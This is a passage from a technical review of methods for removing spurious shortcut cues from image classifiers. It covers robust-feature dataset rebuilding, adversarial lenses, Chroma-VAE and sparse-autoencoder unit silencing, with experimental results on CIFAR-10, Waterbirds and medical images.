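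The theorem concerns independent factors, but a spurious cue usually correlates with the core feature. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) show in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that this correlation creates a further problem for standard autoencoders of this type, which assume that the numbers in the code are independent. If the real factors are correlated, such a model can fit the data perfectly only by mixing them. For example, colour and work indicate the same job in 86% of the photos of cooks and mechanics. A model with a separate, independent number for each would generate photos in which they agree only half the time, so it would fit the data badly.

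Träuble and colleagues confirmed the problem in a study of 4,260 models. A few labels helped separate the factors afterwards, and so did training on pairs of images that shared some factors but not others.

According to *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021), even complete labels are not enough if the method requires independence. The paper proposes conditional independence instead. In the constructed example, colour and work are correlated overall but independent among cooks and among mechanics.

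*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves that factors can be separated without labels under certain conditions. Roughly, each factor must change the image in a direction at right angles to the effects of the others, and the factors must be independent, with at most one following a bell curve. This result is compatible with the earlier theorem because it adds these assumptions. Colour and work would violate the independence assumption.

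Similarly, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that a sparse autoencoder can learn very different features from the same data when only the random seed changes. Someone using SHIFT might therefore have to judge a different list of features after retraining the autoencoder. Even if a method separated every factor perfectly, someone would still have to choose which ones to keep.

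Current strategies against shortcuts rely on heuristics, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The AI-CURE project aims to combine this kind of theory with the study of causes to find conditions under which a remedy provably works.

### When the context is partly evidence

Some cues should be removed even though they carry real information about the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known something that the photo doesn't show, so the best predictor for those photos would use the ink. But a network that helps with the diagnosis will receive photos taken before the doctor has reached a judgement, when there is no ink. The ink should therefore be removed from the training data, even though this lowers the score on the same-distribution test.

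The choice is harder when the cue will still be present and somewhat reliable after training. Suppose uniform colour matches the job 85% of the time, both in training and at the company that will use the classifier, and the work shown in the photo indicates the right job 90% of the time. Deleting colour doesn't change the accuracy, because the best predictor follows the work whenever the two disagree, but it removes information about which answers to trust. The answer is right 98% of the time when colour and work agree, which happens in 78% of photos, and only 61% of the time when they disagree. Keeping colour would let someone check only the doubtful 22%, because without colour all the answers look equally reliable.

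If the context overlaps with the core feature, deleting the context can also lower accuracy. Marks and colleagues warn that SHIFT's deletions may disrupt what the classifier needs for the intended task. Retraining can recover some of the lost accuracy, and in the Bias in Bios experiment it raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but that removing the surroundings affects people's answers much less than a network's. Developers can imitate this by training a classifier on data without the cue and adding the cue's evidence afterwards. In the example of the cooks and mechanics, the work contributes log-odds of 2.20 towards one job. Uniform colour would add or subtract 1.73 at this company, and nothing at one that hands out uniforms at random. This method requires an estimate of how reliable the cue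 is at each workplace, and adding the log-odds is correct only if the cue and the core feature are independent within each occupation.

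## Rebuilding images from the features a chosen network uses

Someone who trusts a particular network can rebuild a dataset so that it keeps the features that network responds to and loses the rest. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) worked out a way to do this for images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They wanted to explain adversarial examples rather than remove shortcuts. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer.

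The hypothesis was that images contain faint patterns that correlate with the label, that networks use these patterns, and that an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image. Testing this required a copy of the training data without them.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E stands for the average over the data, and δ for a change to the image.

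- A feature is *useful* if it goes with the label: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0.
- It is *robust* if it still goes with the label after the worst allowed change to each image: E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it meets the first condition and not the second.

The researcher decides which changes to allow. For the small photos of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues allowed any change of length up to 0.5, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Each photo has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so an evenly spread change of length 0.5 alters each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

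Suppose a faint pattern raises every value by 0.002 in photos of cats and lowers it by 0.002 in photos of dogs. Turning the cat pattern into the dog pattern requires a change of length 0.22, which is within the limit, so the pattern is non-robust even if it predicts the label perfectly in unaltered photos.

Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns. At each step, a search finds the allowed change that most increases the loss on each image, and the network trains on the changed images. A pattern that the search can reverse no longer helps the network predict the label. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) compares the features that survive ordinary and adversarial training in a small artificial model. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features, even in settings where ordinary training kept every feature.

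### The algorithm

The network that chooses the features is called the selector here. The rebuilt dataset should meet two conditions:

- For every feature that the selector uses, E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is the same as in the original data.
- For every other feature, E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] = 0.

Nobody can list all the features of an image, so the algorithm only approximates these conditions. It treats the values in the selector's last hidden layer as the features the selector uses, because the selector computes its answer from a weighted sum of them. Write *g*(*x*) for this list of values. For each training image *x*, the algorithm does the following:

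1. Draw another training image at random, without regard to its label, as the starting point for the rebuilt image *x*<sub>r</sub>.
2. Calculate the distance between the selector's responses to the two images, ‖*g*(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *g*(*x*)‖.
3. Adjust the pixels of *x*<sub>r</sub> slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, keeping every value between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, 1,000 times for CIFAR-10.
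5. Store *x*<sub>r</sub> with the label of *x*.

The adjustments satisfy the first condition because they make the selector respond to the rebuilt image almost as it did to the original. The random starting image helps satisfy the second, since anything it shows, such as a lawn, is unrelated to the label the rebuilt image will carry. This works only if the adjustments don't change the features the selector doesn't use. Ilyas and colleagues state this as an assumption because they had no way to enforce it.

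### Results on CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained selector to rebuild CIFAR-10, then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network as the selector. They also tried starting each rebuilt image from random noise instead of another image. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, first unaltered and then after an attacker has changed them by up to the stated length.

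| Training data and method | Unaltered | Change up to 0.25 | Change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with adversarially trained selector | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| The same, starting from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Rebuilt with ordinary selector | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| The same, starting from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

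A network trained normally on the original photos failed on almost every attacked image, while one trained the same way on the rebuilt photos got nearly half of them right at the weaker attack setting. Only the data had changed, so vulnerability to these attacks depends at least partly on the data. The results also held when the new network had a different design from the selector, so the rebuilt images probably didn't just encode the selector's weights.

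In the control, which used an ordinary selector, the rebuilt images still looked more like their random starting images than like the originals, so most of them seemed to have the wrong label. Yet a network trained on them correctly classified 87.7% of the ordinary test images. The selector's features must have been present in the rebuilt images in a form that people could hardly see. Inspecting a rebuilt dataset by eye is therefore a poor way to check whether a cue has been removed.

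The new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained selector, classifying 48% of attacked test images correctly compared with the selector's 82%. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new network on other sets of images at the weaker setting. It got 77% right on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62% on new rebuilt images and 48% on the original test images. Part of the loss thus came from the usual drop in accuracy on new images, and part from the switch from rebuilt images to real ones.

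That second difference was a serious problem in a harder task. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (Deoli, Vierling and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to photos of rough terrain, in which a network has to assign every pixel to a class. The networks were scored on the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Two networks trained on the original photos each scored 0.69 on the validation photos. When trained on rebuilt photos instead, the networks scored 0.68–0.72 on those photos but only 0.57–0.60 on the original validation photos. Deoli and colleagues call the good training scores misleading, because the predicted regions also looked poor. They had only 794 training photos, so a larger dataset might give better results.

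### How a cue leaks back

An example shows what happens when the selector uses a little of the cue. Let each input be two numbers, *x* = (core, cue), both equal to 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The random start is then equally likely to be (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

If the selector computes only the core, rebuilding (1, 1) from a random start of (−1, −1) gives (1, −1). The core matches the original, and the cue keeps its random starting value. Across the rebuilt dataset, the cue is 1 for half the examples of each label and −1 for the other half, so it carries no information about the label. For the cooks and mechanics, this would be like handing out the uniforms at random before taking the photos.

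Now suppose the selector computes core + 0.2 × cue. Its value is 1.2 for the original and −1.2 for the start, so the adjustments have to raise it by 2.4. The smallest change that does so moves the two numbers in proportion to their weights:

- core: −1 + 2.4 × 1 / 1.04 = 1.31
- cue: −1 + 2.4 × 0.2 / 1.04 = −0.54

Here 1.04 is the sum of the squared weights, 1² + 0.2². The cue has moved 23% of the way from its value in the starting image to its value in the original. Averaged over both possible starting images, the cue is now 0.23 for one label and −0.23 for the other, compared with 1 and −1 before.

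These averages understate how much the rebuilt cue reveals about the label. The cue is always 1 or −0.54 for the first label and always −1 or 0.54 for the second, so a network that could tell these four values apart would recover every label. Real images vary too much for such a clean separation, but a cue with a weak average link to the label can still contain a good deal of information about it.

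The leak grows with the selector's weight on the cue. At a weight of 0.5, the cue's average is 0.6 for the first label. At a weight of 1, rebuilding restores the cue completely.

Leaks also occur in real images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found one in a related dataset, for which Ilyas and colleagues had given each CIFAR-10 photo a random new label and altered the photo slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that label. A network trained on these altered photos classified 63.3% of the original test photos correctly, apparently by using non-robust features alone. Goh trained a simple classifier on the same data using only ten robust features, which should have been unrelated to the new labels. It got 23.5% right, compared with 10% for guessing, so the alterations had carried some robust features too.

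In another version, every photo of a class received the label of the next class, so robust features predicted the wrong class. Goh's classifier then scored 6.8%, which does not suggest a leak, while the network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on this version scored 43.7%. Non-robust features therefore seem to be enough for a network to do far better than chance.

### Robust features can be spurious

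Robustness is a poor guide to whether a feature belongs to the task. A network that identifies waterbirds might use all four of these features, though whether the faint ones count as non-robust depends on the image and the allowed change:

| | Robust | Probably non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Shape of the bird | Fine detail in the feathers |
| Spurious | Water behind the bird | Traces of image compression |

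An adversarially trained selector would tend to keep the bird's shape and the water, but removing shortcuts requires keeping the shape and the feathers.

A background cue survives an attack because it is far too large for a small change to reverse. Suppose water raises the blue value by 0.3 in half the pixels of a CIFAR-sized photo. Removing that difference takes a change of length 6.8. An attacker limited to a length of 0.5 can remove only about 7% of it, so the water remains almost as good a cue as before.

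Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on ordinary and attacked photos, so their results reveal little about how the networks use backgrounds. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree with critics that small changes are only a tiny part of what networks should withstand. They also describe how one network can pass a cue to another. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on such labels would learn the same association. The labels carry the cue in this example, but a selector that uses green backgrounds would pass them on through the rebuilt images in much the same way.

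Adversarial training can even make a network rely more on the background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains this with a linear model, and the two-number example shows the idea. When core and cue always agree, a rule that uses the core gives the same answers as one that uses their average. But a change of length 0.5 can shift the core by 0.5 and the average by only 0.35, because the attacker has to divide the change between two numbers. Adversarial training therefore favours the average. Only a selector that weights core and cue equally restores the cue completely.

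The argument depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Another common limit caps the change to each number separately, so an attacker can change both by the full amount. The average then gives no extra protection unless the cue varies on a larger scale than the core.

To test this on images, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Ten were trained against changes limited in total length, and ten against changes limited at each pixel value. The researchers measured the background gap, which is the accuracy a network loses when random backgrounds replace backgrounds from images of the same class. The gap was larger than in the ordinary networks for nine of the first ten networks and five of the second ten. One network from the first set lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%.

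Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features and retrained only the final layer on Waterbirds. All ten adversarially trained networks in the first set, and six in the second, then lost more accuracy on birds against unusual backgrounds than the ordinary networks did. This result is the most relevant to rebuilding images because the rebuilding algorithm copies the features that feed into the final layer. It suggests that an adversarially trained selector would preserve the Waterbirds shortcut, although Moayeri and colleagues didn't rebuild any images.

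The effect has exceptions. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that adversarial training that limits the change to each input value can reduce reliance on a cue when the cue is moderately linked to the label, or when the link is strong but the core feature is easier to separate than the cue. When the link is strong and the cue is easier to separate, both kinds of adversarial training can increase reliance on the cue. They used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, and note that ease of separation is hard to measure in real images. For a dataset like Waterbirds, the results of Moayeri and colleagues are probably the better guide.

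An adversarially trained selector looks more promising for faint cues, such as camera and compression traces. Removing non-robust features may help even when nobody attacks the network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks outperform ordinary ones, and presents evidence that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks.

Discarding all faint patterns may remove some that belong to the task along with the shortcuts. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks can classify medical images better than chance from faint patterns alone. The test, which follows the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, can't distinguish a subtle sign of disease from a trace of the scanner.

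### Where the selector comes from

This method removes a cue only if the selector ignores it. Ordinary training on the biased data won't produce such a selector if the cue is the better evidence. In the photos of cooks and mechanics, the best predictor gives the work a weight of 2.20 and the uniform's colour a weight of 2.94. Each feature is 1 if it points to a cook and −1 if it points to a mechanic. Suppose we use this predictor to rebuild a photo of a cook in white from one of a mechanic in blue, again by the smallest change. The rebuilt photo has a value of 0.67 for the work and 1.24 for the colour. The original has 1 for both, so the rebuilt photo shows less of the work and more of the shortcut.

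This makes the proposal circular as a general cure for shortcuts, because it needs a network that has already avoided the shortcut, and someone who has such a network could use it directly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the selector also did better than the network trained on the rebuilt data, both on unaltered photos (90.8% against 85.4%) and under attack.

Rebuilding could still be worthwhile for someone who wants to train a network of a different design or give other people data without the cue. The selector might also be trained on a small balanced dataset. The 10,000 photos of cooks and mechanics include 500 people in the less common uniform. Adding 500 in the usual one, with both groups divided evenly between the occupations, gives a set of 1,000 in which colour doesn't predict the job. A selector trained on these could then rebuild all 10,000 photos. But it would preserve only the features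 it had learned from the 1,000, so it isn't obvious that a network trained on the rebuilt photos would do better than the selector itself.

A selector can also pass on a cue that doesn't affect its answers, because the algorithm matches every value in the last hidden layer, including any with zero weight in the final step. If one value represents the core and another the cue, the rebuilt image will reproduce both. Whoever rebuilds the data would have to check the hidden layer as well as the answers, or match only the values that someone has judged relevant, as SHIFT does with a language model's features.

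### Non-robust features re-emerge

Even a suitable selector doesn't determine what the next network will learn. In January 2026, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, published evidence that networks trained on robust rebuilt datasets return to non-robust features. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to a fixed number of 255ths:

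| Network | Unaltered | Up to 3/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on original photos | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training on original photos | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary training on rebuilt photos | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

At the stronger setting, the benefit of the rebuilt data almost disappeared. Crawford and colleagues considered two explanations. The new network might have had weaknesses unrelated to any pattern in the data, or it might have learned non-robust features from the rebuilt photos.

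To decide between them, they trained four more networks the same way from different random starting weights. An attack that exploits a quirk of one network should have little effect on the others, whereas one that alters a pattern in the data should affect them all. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks left the combined output of the other four nearly unchanged. Most attacks had therefore altered features that the networks shared.

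Crawford and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset again, using the new network as the selector. The rebuilt images looked like their random starting images, as they do with an ordinary selector, whereas those made with the adversarially trained selector had looked like the originals. The team compared the images only by eye, but the comparison agrees with the result of the attacks. Attacks on networks trained with a second dataset, SVHN, showed a similar pattern.

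Their explanation is that robust features contain useful non-robust ones. For example, a rebuilt photo might show a cat's ear clearly, but a new network could still identify the ear by a faint detail within it. The image contains the selector's features, but ordinary training doesn't make the new network combine the details as the selector does.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had raised a related objection to the original definitions. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For example, the robust feature could be a photo's average brightness, and its counterpart could be the same value with the sign flipped whenever some pixel lies between two of the 256 brightness levels. A tiny change to the photo reverses the counterpart, but the two features are identical on every ordinary image file, so no dataset of such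 files can determine which one a network learns. Nakkiran concludes that the definition depends on which classifiers one considers, and calls it vacuous.

A background that rebuilding has made independent of the label no longer helps a network predict that label. The re-emergence result concerns faint patterns, and it doesn't show that a network would learn to use such a background again. But if rebuilding leaves a trace of the cue, as in the two-number example, a new network may learn to use that trace even if the selector gave it little weight.

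## Removing shortcuts with a trained encoder and decoder

The rebuilding algorithm of Ilyas and colleagues needs a selector that already ignores the spurious cue. Three other designs avoid this requirement by training an encoder and a decoder on the biased data itself. Each relies on an assumption about how spurious cues differ from core features.

### The adversarial lens

A lens is a small network that takes an image and returns an edited copy. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues used one for self-supervised learning in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020). In self-supervised learning, a network trains on labels that a program creates from the images. In one task, the program rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to recognise the rotation. Researchers hope that the network will learn about objects this way, so that its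 features will be useful for other tasks. But a watermark also shows which way is up, so the network can solve the task without learning much about objects.

The lens sits in front of this network, and the two train together with opposite objectives. The network minimises its loss on the rotation task. The lens minimises

−(loss on the rotation task) + λ Σ(*x*′ − *x*)²

where *x* is a pixel value in the original image and *x*′ is the same value in the edited copy. The first term rewards edits that make the network fail. The second penalises changes to the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Inside the lens, an encoder compresses the image and a decoder expands it again. Direct connections between them carry the fine detail across, so the lens can easily leave an image as it was.

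The method assumes that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for a lens to remove. To test this, Minderer and colleagues planted two cues in CIFAR-10 that gave away the rotation. One was a small arrow. The other was a slight shift between the colour channels, like the colour fringes that a camera can produce. They then used the network's features to classify the objects in the photos:

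| Planted cue | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Colour shift | 19.3% | 73.5% |

Without a planted cue, the accuracy was 81.8%, so the lens recovered about 90% of what the cues had cost.

The penalty limits which cues the lens can remove. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photo by 0.01 adds 0.3 to the sum of squares. Recolouring a dot of 25 pixels, by changing its 75 values by 0.5, adds 19. Changing the whole photo by 0.1 adds 31. A lens therefore incurs a smaller penalty for erasing a faint pattern everywhere, or a strong one in a small area, than for erasing a strong one that fills the image. In one of the larger experiments, the lens could replace some of the researchers' manual precautions against shortcuts but not the step that standardised colours, probably because changing colours across a whole image incurs a large penalty.

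On ImageNet without artificially added shortcuts, the lens improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points across four self-supervised tasks. It also recovered about half the accuracy lost by training on video frames, which often contain logos and text, instead of ImageNet photos.

However, the lens doesn't distinguish between spurious cues and core features. In the rotation task it concealed watermarks, but it also altered the eyes and noses of dogs, even when the penalty was high. At a lower penalty it altered their legs too. *Navigating Shortcuts*, a survey, says the method relies on good reconstruction to leave the important features alone. But a squared-error penalty protects features that cover many pixels, and important features may cover few, such as a hairline fracture in an X-ray.

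Minderer and colleagues dealt with this by using the network's features from both the edited and the original images for later tasks, so that no information was lost. This makes sense when the later tasks are unknown, but it would restore a cue that someone wanted to remove.

### A lens for labelled data

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, adapted the lens to ordinary classification. (Müller later led the work on finding shortcuts with an autoencoder.) Their lens consists of two networks, one to decide where to edit and the other to decide what to put there:

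*I*′ = *A* · *R* + (1 − *A*) · *I*

*I* is the original image and *I*′ is the edited one. *A* contains a number for each pixel, from 0 (keep) to 1 (replace), and *R* contains the replacement pixels. For example, if the original pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the replacement pixel has a brightness of 0.3, and *A* is 0.9, then the new brightness is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35.

The classifier minimises its usual loss on the edited images. The lens minimises

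λ · max(0, mean(*A*) − ρ) − (loss of the classifier)

so it can replace a share ρ of the image without any penalty. With their settings for CIFAR-10, ρ was 2.5%, or about 26 of the 1,024 pixels, and λ was 15. Replacing a further 5% of the image would therefore cost the lens 0.75. For comparison, a classifier that guesses among ten classes has a loss of 2.30. If erasing part of a cat's face raised the loss by more than 0.75, the lens would gain by doing it.

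During training, the two networks tended to cycle. Once the lens had removed a cue, the classifier stopped using it, so the lens stopped removing it. Müller and colleagues prevented this by also giving the classifier unedited images, so it kept using the cue. But this classifier has still trained on the shortcut. Someone who wanted a rebuilt dataset could run all the images through the trained lens and train a new classifier on only the edited copies.

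They planted cues in CIFAR-10 and in greyscale ImageNet photos of geese and pelicans, then tested the classifiers on images without the cues:

| Training images | Planted cue | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose colour shows the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dot whose position shows the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans | None | 78.9% | 76.1% |
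| Geese and pelicans | Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans | Text watermark over the whole image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens recovered 80–90% of the lost accuracy for the dots and the logo, but only about a third for the watermark, which covered the largest area. The best ρ for the second type of dot was close to the share of the image it covered. Müller and colleagues found the best ρ by trying different values and checking them on clean images. Someone who didn't know the cue and had no clean images couldn't choose ρ this way.

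They also applied the lens to chest X-rays labelled as healthy, COVID-19 or pneumonia. Without it, heat maps showed that the classifier focused on the corners of the images, mostly on text. With the lens, the maps highlighted the lungs and other more relevant areas, and the edited X-rays had lost many of their markers and letters. This dataset has no version without shortcuts, so no accuracy figure shows whether the classifier got better at recognising disease. DeGrave's experiments suggest it may not have, because cropping out the markers did not help networks perform better at other hospitals. The heat maps also can't rule out a cue inside the lungs' outline, such as the contrast of a particular scanner.

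Müller and colleagues leave large cues, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, to future work.

### Dividing the latent code

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) base *Chroma-VAE* on the observation that a shortcut often takes very little information to store. They added a blue patch to 90% of the photos of blond people in CelebA and trained networks to recognise blond hair. The narrower they made the layer just before the output, the more the network relied on the patch. Networks with a wider layer also used other parts of the photo.

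Chroma-VAE uses this tendency to trap the shortcut. It is a variational autoencoder whose latent code has two parts, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, and training proceeds in two stages:

1. Train the encoder and decoder together with a classifier. The decoder reads both parts of the code, but the classifier reads only *z*<sub>1</sub>.
2. Discard this classifier, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on *z*<sub>2</sub>.

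The loss in the first stage is

reconstruction error + code penalty + λ × classification loss

The code penalty keeps the numbers in the code close to a standard bell curve. Only the last term depends on the labels, and it affects the code only through *z*<sub>1</sub>. Since *z*<sub>1</sub> is small, the easiest way to reduce the classification loss is to store the shortcut there. The decoder also needs the rest of the image, so the encoder stores it in *z*<sub>2</sub>.

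The same network can rebuild the dataset as images. For each training image, one keeps *z*<sub>2</sub>, replaces *z*<sub>1</sub> with random numbers, decodes the result and attaches the original label. When Yang and colleagues did this with red and green digits, the digits kept their shape but came out in either colour.

In those digits, shape gave the right label 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the shifted test:

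| Classifier | Same-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| Classifier on *z*<sub>1</sub> | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Classifier on *z*<sub>2</sub> | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Network trained on black-and-white digits | 60.8% | 65.6% |

The classifier on *z*<sub>2</sub> came close to 75% accuracy, the most that shape allows. It also beat the network trained without any colour, so removing the colour cue can't fully explain its accuracy. Part of the gain may come from using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training examples with the most similar codes and takes a vote among their labels. Voting tends to average out wrong labels, and a quarter of the labels here disagreed with the shape.

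Chroma-VAE also raised worst-group accuracy when the cue matched the label in every training image. Such data has no exceptions to the cue, which some other methods need to learn from. When the label was blond hair and the cue was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 29.4% to 54.4%. On images that joined a digit to a piece of clothing, with the digit as the cue, it rose from 0.6% to 73.8%.

On chest X-rays from two sources, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the autoencoder, which probably failed to capture some signs of pneumonia. They suggest stronger image generators, such as diffusion models, might capture more.

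### When the division fails

The size of *z*<sub>1</sub> is crucial. In the experiment with coloured digits, the best results came from giving *z*<sub>1</sub> eight of the code's 32 numbers. When *z*<sub>1</sub> had 24 of the 32, it stored the digit's shape as well as its colour. The images decoded from *z*<sub>2</sub> then looked less like the originals, and a classifier trained on *z*<sub>2</sub> would have had little information left to use.

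If the shortcut contains more information than *z*<sub>1</sub> can hold, some of it ends up in *z*<sub>2</sub>. Yang and colleagues expected this problem with backgrounds, which contain far more information than a coloured patch. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, confirmed it on Waterbirds, using training images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Chroma-VAE's accuracy on the worst group was 11.2%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was higher (70.5% compared with 56.8%), but most of the test images show landbirds, so it may just have predicted "landbird" more often.

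Pal and colleagues also tested Chroma-VAE on recognising tumours in microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. At two hospitals that had supplied no training images, it was right 74.5% of the time, and a classifier trained the ordinary way was right 81.6% of the time. At the hospitals that had supplied training images, the figures were 82.6% and 95.6%. Chroma-VAE lost less accuracy at the new hospitals only because it started much lower. Its code had probably lost details of the tumours along with traces of the hospital.

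A more basic objection is that even when Chroma-VAE seems to work, its encoder only scales down the cue in *z*<sub>2</sub> and doesn't remove it. Pal and colleagues give this as the reason most of the method's advantage disappears when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces the nearest-neighbour classifier.

Suppose that in the codes for the cooks and mechanics, the work is 1 or −1 and the uniform's colour is 0.1 or −0.1. Photos that differ in the work are at least 2 apart, while a different colour adds a distance of only 0.2. If the photos also vary in many other ways, colour hardly affects which ones are nearest, so the vote follows the work. But logistic regression learns its own weights, so it can multiply the colour by ten, and it will, because colour is the better evidence in the training data. The cue has leaked into *z*<sub>2</sub>, even though the nearest-neighbour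 classifier hardly uses it. This matters for anyone who wants to share the rebuilt data, because other people may train any kind of network on it.

Encouraging the numbers in the code to be independent doesn't help. When Yang and colleagues tried this by making the code penalty ten times stronger than usual, accuracy on the shifted digits fell from 72.4% to 62.8%. They suspect this happens because colour and shape are both correlated with the label, and so with each other, a difficulty that Träuble and colleagues described.

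### Dividing the code when the cue has labels

If someone has labelled the cue, the encoder no longer has to infer what belongs in which part. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of using such labels. (This is Sarah Müller, not the Müller of the lens.) One part of the code predicts the disease, the other predicts the cue, and training minimises

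(disease loss + cue loss) / 2 + λ × dependence between the two parts

The networks had no decoder, so the experiments tested how the code was divided but not how images were rebuilt. For chest X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. For eye scans, the disease was a type of deposit under the retina and the cue was a filter that removed a narrow band of frequencies. In the training data, the cue matched the disease label 95% of the time.

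The table gives the AUC when the link between cue and disease was reversed. It also shows how often a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the cue from the part of the code meant for the disease, where 50% is chance:

| Method | X-rays: AUC | X-rays: cue recovered | Eye scans: AUC | Eye scans: cue recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
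| Dependence penalty | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Both | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |

Rebalancing means training on the rare combinations of disease and cue more often. On the eye scans, it raised the AUC to 0.90 even though the cue remained almost as easy to recover as before. A good score on a shifted test is therefore weak evidence that the cue is gone.

The penalty in the table, distance correlation, is zero only if the two parts are independent. Without rebalancing, it achieved almost nothing on the X-rays, while a penalty based on mutual information reached 0.85 on the X-rays and 0.97 on the eye scans. The task is therefore possible even though disease and cue are correlated.

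The low figures for recovering the cue may understate how much of it remains. Pal and colleagues found that an encoder can hide a cue from nearest neighbours by scaling it down, so a trained classifier might recover more than 54%.

### Rebuilding embeddings

The third design leaves the pixels alone and rebuilds the embeddings that a trained classifier computes just before its final step. Ahsan and colleagues, whose skin photos with coloured bandages appeared earlier, do this with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that SHIFT uses for language models:

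1. Run the training images through the classifier and collect their embeddings.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these embeddings.
3. Take a small set of images labelled for the cue, and calculate how strongly each hidden unit's activity correlates with the cue.
4. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
5. Decode the remaining activity into a new embedding and pass it to the classifier's unchanged final step.

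The autoencoder's loss has the same two parts as in SHIFT:

mean squared error + λ × mean total activity

The method assumes that some of the units respond to the cue and not to the core feature.

The version that needs the fewest labels uses labelled images from only one class, for example 25 benign growths with bandages and 25 without. Using one class also avoids silencing a useful unit by mistake. Across all the photos of cooks and mechanics, a unit that responds to the work has a correlation of 0.72 with the uniform's colour, because both indicate the job. Among cooks alone, the correlation is zero, so the unit would not be silenced. Taking equal numbers of images from all four groups also prevents this mistake.

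Ahsan and colleagues compared the method with retraining only the classifier's final step, which needed labelled images from all four groups. These are the worst-group accuracies with 25 images per group:

| Images and network | Original classifier | Units silenced (50 labels) | Final step retrained (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photos, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 20.6% |
| Skin photos, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% |
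| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the worst group is malignant growths with bandages. The original classifier missed two-thirds of these cancers, while the altered one missed about a quarter. Average accuracy also rose in all four cases. However, each test group contained only 100 images, so a figure such as 74% is uncertain by about nine points either way.

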